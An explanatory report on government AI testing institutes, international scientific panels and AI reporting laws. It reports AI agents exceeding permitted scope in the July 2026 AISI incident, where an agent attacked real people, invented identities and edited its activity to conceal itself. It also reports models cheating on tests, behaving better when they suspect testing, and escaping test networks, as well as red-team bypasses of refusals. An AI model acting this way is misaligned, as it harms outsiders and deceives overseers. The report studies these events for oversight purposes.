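The quarterly reporting never began. The bureau took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024, and in mid-November AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The only compulsory collection known to have happened under the order was the survey, almost a year earlier.

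### What governments did with the proposals

Governments built the in-house testing teams that Whittlestone and Clark had proposed in 2021. AISI and CAISI went further than the proposal by testing unreleased models, though under voluntary agreements. CAISI kept much the same job after the president changed and it was renamed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge resembled the contests Whittlestone and Clark had suggested.

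The idea of regular official statistics on AI progress has made less headway. The best-known figures still come from outside government, including METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and Stanford's AI Index, whose steering committee Clark co-chaired. The prediction that companies would fill the gap has partly come true. For example, figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, or from outsiders using data those companies provide.

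Compulsory reporting returned through laws in the EU and some US states. The federal executive order of June 2026 revived some tasks from Biden's order, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but made participation voluntary for companies. Britain has not made reports on training runs compulsory.

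## How government institutes test AI models, 2023–2026

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. In June the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised the government early access to their models. In November Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, critics said the institute might slow innovation or repeat what companies were already doing.

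The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. It was part of NIST, the government's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### Why the institutes hired from AI companies

The companies' promises were of little use without staff who could test frontier models. By February 2024, AISI had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford University, hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research at OpenAI.

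Biologists and security specialists can write good test questions, but getting the best answers out of a model takes experience with models. In 2023 most people with that experience worked for a few companies. AISI also hired from universities and the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, so he knew which results the security services need.

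### Money, staff and legal powers

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, according to a July article by Transformer. Congress had appropriated $10 million, and a government technology fund had lent another $10 million to spend over two years. AISI had more than three times the staff and almost six times as much money, which works out to a little under $90 million a year. It has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so CAISI has at most about 33. The same article says the British government has put £360 million (about $480 million) into AISI, which must be a total for several years.

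Neither institute can compel access to a model or block its release. AISI gets access through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he intended to make the agreements compulsory and did not expect President Trump to object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. MPs were still asking for such a law in November 2026.

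The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in the same month as Kyle's promise. It said the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI still studies some effects on society, including emotional dependence on chatbots, but ministers now need another source for evidence on whether a model treats ethnic groups differently.

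CAISI's position is less secure because no law defines its job. In 2026 it signed new testing agreements with companies but had to stop publishing its assessments. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give it a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule prevented it. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI seems to get. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth.

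The difference in resources may already affect what the institutes find. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that AISI had discovered but none that CAISI had. However, companies choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported other weaknesses privately.

### Getting access to a model

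In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share research and access. Their first public joint tests, late that year, were of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Both companies provided their models before release. The institutes published the Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release on 22 October, and published the o1 results 13 days after that model's release.

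Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than other models on biological research and engineering tasks, but testers found several ways around its safeguards. It also reports that OpenAI's o1 performed about as well overall as the older GPT-4o but had trouble using tools, so its score may understate its ability.

Testing in 2026 starts in much the same way. A company agrees to give AISI access to a model, often an unfinished version, and AISI usually sends the model tasks over the internet. If a task requires the model to run programs, they run on AISI's machines inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from other systems.

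AISI often asks for a version of the model with weaker safeguards than customers get. Companies normally use classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block misuse. If these are on, a test of hacking ability may mostly measure how well the classifiers work. AISI therefore has the company switch them off to measure the model's underlying ability, and tests the safeguards separately.

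Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because it feared that people would use the model to attack computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

### Questions, tasks and simulated networks

The quickest tests are sets of questions. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experimental design. It can compare models' scores with those of people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

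Longer tasks test whether a model can apply what it knows. In one type of task, the model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure, and other models grade them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. To check the grading, AISI had people carry out some of the procedures in a laboratory.

AISI tests models' hacking ability with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in spring 2026. Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, and the older GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%. A program can mark these tasks, which makes them easy to repeat.

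AISI first adapted puzzles from public hacking contests, then started building whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and had no defenders watching for an attack (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Real attackers have to do more than solve separate puzzles. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a company network requires 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

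When AISI reported on GPT-5.5, the model had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and no model had completed Cooling Tower. By mid-May, Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, and GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The first report's finding on Cooling Tower was therefore out of date within a few weeks. GPT-5.5's one additional success means very little, because a result from ten attempts can easily change by one through chance.

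### Attacks on safeguards and studies with people

Some staff measure what a model can do, while others try to make it do things its developer has forbidden. A reporter watched four of them ask a chatbot for help with making anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the request until it gave them a list of materials and instructions. The team, led by Xander Davies, also got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The time an attack takes is also a useful measure. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, staff needed minutes to find a method that worked on almost any forbidden request for one model, but several hours for a model released six months later.

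AISI also studies whether models help people. In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% had succeeded with only the internet, about 54% would have succeeded with a model. Writing instructions is only part of the work, and the figure does not measure how many of these people could have carried them out.

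### Who receives the results

AISI tells the company about the weaknesses it finds. The company tries to fix them and reports back, and AISI can then attack the safeguards again. Companies have a practical reason to cooperate, since they get expert testing at public expense. But OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes use different tests.

AISI works with the security agencies, especially the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which turns AISI's results into advice for companies and public bodies. AISI's directors can also speak directly to ministers. The public gets less detail, because AISI withholds its most dangerous test tasks and some of its results to avoid helping attackers.

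### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

On 18 December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined two years of testing on more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best result that any model had achieved by each date. The report did not rank companies, which probably made it easier to publish results from models the companies had shared in confidence.

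| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Hacking tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% |
| Length of hacking task with a 50% chance of success | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below the experts, 2022 | 60% above |
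| Tasks a model would need to copy itself to other computers | 5% success, 2023 | 60% |

AISI used these results to estimate a doubling time of at most about eight months for hacking tasks. A model had also, for the first time, completed a hacking task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. In biology, a score 60% above the experts' 38% is about 61%, so models were still getting many questions wrong.

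AISI had no evidence that models were copying themselves without being told to. Some models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but AISI had not seen any do this on their own. It had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

The government described the publication as evidence for decision-makers rather than policy recommendations. It was one of the fullest public accounts of frontier models by any government. It combined test results for many models in one format, so an official could see how the models were changing without reading dozens of technical documents.

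### How quickly the figures went out of date

AISI calculated the eight-month doubling time in November 2025. In February 2026 it recalculated and got 4.7 months, for tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. That means 5.9-fold growth over a year instead of 2.8-fold, so anyone who planned for 2026 using the December figure would have expected less than half the growth AISI was projecting two months later. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the February estimate was internal, and AISI did not publish it until May. By then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had considerably exceeded even the faster trend.

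AISI had also started building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. AISI had planted an attack route in its earlier ranges but not in this one, so a model would have to discover one. Designing, building and securing the network took five months. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

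AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two models succeeded in every run they finished. They started on a computer connected to the network, with no passwords, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research department's main administrator. AISI gave them this objective and no further help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models studied how the systems worked, tested ideas, and built or repaired their own tools.

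| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, though they do not prove that the model will always succeed. If p is the chance of success in a single run, the chance of 12 successes is

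p^12

This is about 5% when p is 0.78, so a true success rate much below 78% is unlikely. This estimate applies only to this network, however, and a set-up error made the network easier to attack. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside, and so reach protected servers without first breaking through the outer ones. AISI had also switched off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. No security staff were watching, and the companies' safeguards against hacking were off.

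The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' general hacking ability, since they might have done better with more computing or human help. It is less clearly true of Zero Energy as AISI intended it, because the models might have taken longer or failed if they had started outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

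The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded quickly. He considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, though he did not think the result showed that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He expected open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027. Although AISI's *Trends Report* was less than a year old, he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

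Ministers may have known slightly earlier. AISI's directors almost certainly knew the result when they wrote to the prime minister two days before publication. AISI had already published other tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. It probably spent some of the next nine weeks finishing the range, which it began only after Mythos Preview had beaten The Last Ones in April.

### What the tests miss

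Zero Energy shows how hard it is to keep tests difficult enough. The range took five months of specialist work to build, and a model then solved it for $168. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will have roughly doubled by the time such a range is finished. AISI's short tasks have the same problem. They take a human expert up to 12 hours, and by May the best models almost always solved even the longest. Once a model passes every task, the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

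Testers also have to decide how much computing to allow. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AISI normally limits them to 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. It has allowed more on ranges. In its April tests it gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million on Zero Energy, 29 times the limit for the short tasks. A government unable to afford long runs might have concluded that the model could not break in.

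Testers also have little time before a release. AISI can run many copies of a model at once, so 12 two-day attempts can take less than 24 days. It cannot speed up studies with volunteers or in laboratories this way, so they are hard to fit into the last weeks. The company may also change the model after the test, and the results are a good guide to the released version only if those changes are small.

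Testing errors can also make models look better than they are. In July 2026, AISI found that all five models it checked had tried to cheat on hacking tests, which can make a model look more capable than it is (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models also often suspect they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use.

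An institute cannot test a model without access to it, and a company can refuse access, provide it late or exclude the model it uses internally. AISI lost access to one model in 2026. Even with access, AISI often cannot tell how well an ability would work in real conditions. After the April tests, it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Eight months later, Zero Energy answered part of that question for other models.

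### When a test reached real people

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in total. The companies' classifiers were off, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The testers found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

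The agent was using Anthropic's Mythos 5. It had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages directly to real people, and one person who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm but said that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

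It counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Two were in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 were in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

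AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs the instructions were wrong, and the agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. In other runs the instructions were correct, but the agent behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI had accepted the risk of giving those earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider that decision soon enough as models improved.

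The test was meant to measure hacking ability, but AISI learned something more important from it about how a model might pursue a goal. It learned this only because its general security monitoring detected the traffic, three days after the activity began. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and it has since been checking old tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. The public heard about the incident on 4 August, a week after AISI discovered it. Most official information about AI takes much longer to become public.

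It is harder to establish whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In some replays, the researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and it attacked just as often.

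The targets in the replays were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct there even though its reasoning was bad. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what the model believed in July. The mismatch between its answers and its actions is harder to dismiss. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies, and they advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning contains the claim that nothing is real.

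Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), however, the company recalled three other cases in which its models had got into real computer systems during tests. In those cases, an outside tester had misconfigured the environment and accidentally given the models internet access. AISI had given access deliberately, but in both situations the models' safeguards against hacking were off. A government that tests dangerous abilities therefore takes on some of the risk it is trying to measure, and AISI (2026) concluded that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

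AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it is working. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This protected outsiders but made the test less realistic, since a human attacker could have looked things up and downloaded tools.

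## International scientific panels and their reports, 2023–2026

Few governments can test a frontier model as AISI does. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess such models at all, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body. These governments depend heavily on scientists who read the research and summarise it for them. The International AI Safety Report has provided such summaries since 2024, and the UN panel since 2026. The EU also has a scientific panel, but its main job is to help officials enforce the AI Act.

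### How the International AI Safety Report is made

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Britain commissioned the resulting International AI Safety Report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), published by the report's Office of the Chair. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report. AISI and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio advises, provide the secretariat.

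More than 30 people wrote the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel named by governments. The writers decided which comments to accept.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel. An early list in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* included academics such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and officials such as Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. The countries named in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Panel members give technical feedback but cannot block a finding.

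The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Staff at these companies could correct mistakes about their own models, but they were not obliged to say if an unpublished test contradicted the draft.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the facts. Bengio still gives his own opinions elsewhere. When the 2026 edition came out, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

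Even a report without recommendations involves judgement about which subjects to cover. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition omitted these and concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, partly because the UN panel was going to cover the broader effects.

### Editions, updates and lag

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
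| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
| First full report | January 2025 | The same, in more depth |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Capabilities, emerging risks and safeguards |

The International AI Safety Report added short updates because AI was changing too fast for one report a year, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), reviewed a year of work on safeguards. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reported that the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled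 in 2025, but that nobody knew how well the frameworks worked in practice.

The updates shortened the wait between the first two editions, but no further update appears to have come out in the ten months since February 2026, while the third is pending.

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so the newest was about nine weeks old on publication. That is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors. At METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons, a nine-week-old figure is too low by a factor of about 1.5. By early December 2026, the newest evidence was a year old and the factor was about 10.

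The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The press release from the Office of the Chair also mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". These statements can both be true because models succeed less often on longer tasks. By November 2026, the best public models had a time horizon about 12 times that of GPT-5, one of the models in the report, though METR had measured theirs on newer tasks.

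Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's computer systems. People stopped the agents, so the incident does not strictly contradict the statement. But an official who had taken it to mean that agents would stay inside their test environments would have been wrong within months.

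The edition also includes four scenarios for AI up to 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that range from stagnation to faster progress. They are likely to stay useful for longer than any single test score. A minister who planned for the fastest scenario as well as the middle ones would have been less surprised by 2026.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may produce rules that are ineffective or harmful and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues set out what researchers know and where the gaps are, but they do not say when a government should act.

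One can write the choice as a comparison. Acting now is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the risk is real, H is the harm a rule would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the rule, including the cost of being stuck with a bad one. If H is 20 times C, acting makes sense once p is above 5%, which is far less than proof. However, if good evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does, waiting may still be better. In practice nobody has reliable values for any of these quantities, and much of the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is about who should have to supply them.

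Opponents of early regulation often say that the evidence is too thin. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest models, partly because he wanted any such law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues argued that governments should base policy on evidence more consistently and also use policy to produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who examine models.

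Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New risks leave little evidence before they occur, and some harms are hard to measure. They compared the situation with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the relevant data, so if regulators may act only on published proof, a company can protect itself from regulation by not running a test or not publishing the result.

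Casper and his co-authors proposed 15 regulatory goals meant to generate evidence, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. The two papers are closer than the slogans suggest, and Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 safety report. Both papers would have governments require more disclosure now. A government can require disclosure without first deciding how dangerous AI is, because a rule that companies must share test results does little harm if the results turn out to be reassuring.

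The harder disagreement is over rules that restrict what companies may do. Findings from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI give some support to waiting for evidence before making such rules. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use and found that governments and companies rarely measured whether they worked, so acting early has so far produced many rules of unknown value. The Hugging Face incident supports acting early. In February 2026, a government that insisted on evidence from outside the laboratory would have had little reason to prepare for agents escaping from tests. Some agents later did escape, and the damage was limited, but governments cannot count on the first case of every risk being mild.

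### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a shortlist drawn up by the secretary-general. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They come from all regions of the world and from law, ethics and the social sciences as well as computing. Two are from the United States and two from China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

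The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that it had to be ready for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report's newest sources date from 1 June, so it was only about a month out of date when published. But diplomats set the timetable for the annual reports. The next one is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

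The panel covers a much wider range of subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including schools, farming, elections and children's rights, though its mandate excludes military AI. Its work therefore includes facts that tests of frontier models are unlikely to reveal, such as translation errors that health ministries need to know about. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

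The members acknowledged that they had little information about frontier models. They wrote that, although some laws require disclosure, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The members based their own account on published work and had no private source to check it against.

This was one of several complaints by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They pointed out that the panel criticised companies for assessing themselves, then used test scores and forecasts that came from developers or people close to them without explaining how it had corrected for this. They also objected that:

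- The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests.
- Its job was to record scientific disagreement, but it mostly presented a broad consensus.
- It gave prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of its best-known members, without explaining how it had chosen its priorities.

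Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence of improper influence. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea. The panel could easily publish declarations of interest, which other international scientific bodies already collect. Its reliance on developers' evidence is harder to fix, because it has no right to test models and therefore has few alternatives. It could at least state who produced each figure.

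The panel can also publish short briefs between annual reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) noted that this panel was quite different from most scientific panels because its draft mandate called for timely, adaptable work. The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dealt with the Hugging Face incident. The panel released it on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events ended and before editing was complete.

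According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication between agents. Some agents hid their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The panel used disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and other research, as it had no inside access of its own.

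The members drew two lessons in their press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The first was that OpenAI had neglected basic security, which is fairly easy to fix. The second, more worrying, lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal having done so. The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. They described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but did not recommend any.

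The brief quickly got governments' attention. On the day it came out, Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed it, and 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. But Finland's president and Norway's prime minister produced the declaration, which must have been in preparation before the brief appeared. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. The panel had given all of these governments its account of the incident, but they drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

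### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The European Commission appointed its scientific panel in early June 2026, nearly two years after the AI Act came into force. The panel has 60 independent experts, with no more than three from any one country (CorCom's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Their subjects include general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods (The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). One member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, is also Lead Scientific Adviser, apparently the post the Commission advertised in late 2024 (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

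The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities. It does not write a public survey of the field. Its most unusual task is to warn the AI Office about systemic risks, which La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea Che ricaduta sulla scuola?* lists among its responsibilities. Article 90 of the Act calls such a warning a "qualified alert". The panel can send one in either of two situations:

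- It has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
- It suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the company.

The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then choose to investigate by demanding documents from the company and, if these are not enough, evaluating the model itself. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company when the panel needs it for its work. The panel cannot demand anything itself, but it can do more than the other two groups.

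There appears to be no public report of an alert as of early December 2026, though the panel may have sent one confidentially. The AI Office does not need an alert to formally request information from companies. It sent its first such requests on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned the safety and security of models, and the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

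The alert is likely to be most useful when an expert notices something that officials have missed, such as a new paper showing that a released model has a dangerous ability. It is less useful for unreleased models, because the panel needs facts to justify an alert and its members may have none about a model that only the company's staff have used. Someone who learned about such a model while working for the company might be bound to keep that information secret.

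### Speed, independence and access compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair and his team choose the writers; governments name advisers | UN General Assembly, from a shortlist | European Commission |
| Speed | Newest evidence nine weeks old in 2026; two updates in 2025, none since | Newest evidence one month old in July 2026; first brief two months after an incident | Can send an alert at any time |
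| Control over the content | Writers have the final say | Panel has the final say | Panel gives advice; Commission decides what to do |
| Main doubt about independence | Secretariat partly inside a UK government institute | No published declarations of interest; donors' terms unknown | Experts advise the body that appointed them |
| Non-public information | None by right | None by right | Can ask the Commission to request it |

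The UN panel has published the fastest, helped by a deadline and by work others had already done. The EU panel's speed is still untested, but the panel could be even faster because an alert does not require a survey of the whole field or comments from 30 governments.

Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's AI panel than over those of the UN's climate panel. Tucker and colleagues point out that governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line. That is slow and can weaken the wording, but governments that have approved a text find it harder to dismiss later. The AI reports can come out sooner and be blunter, but governments can ignore them more easily.

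The three groups also overlap. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and is a member of the third. At least three other EU panel members helped write the 2026 safety report or served as senior advisers to it, and two UN panel members were also senior advisers. The overlap is partly because few people have the right expertise, and it helps the groups avoid duplicating work. But if all three reach the same conclusion, a government should not count it as three independent opinions, especially when the groups have all read the same papers and company disclosures.

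## Laws that make companies report, 2025–2026

Scientific panels have no legal right to companies' unpublished evidence, but since August 2025 developers of the most powerful models have been legally required to report to some governments. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Governments still learned about most of these cases when the companies chose to tell them.

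### What companies have to report

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice should normally arrive before training has gone far. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

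A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs it gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, although the Code allows a short delay in some cases. The report describes the model, the company's tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. Incident deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved:

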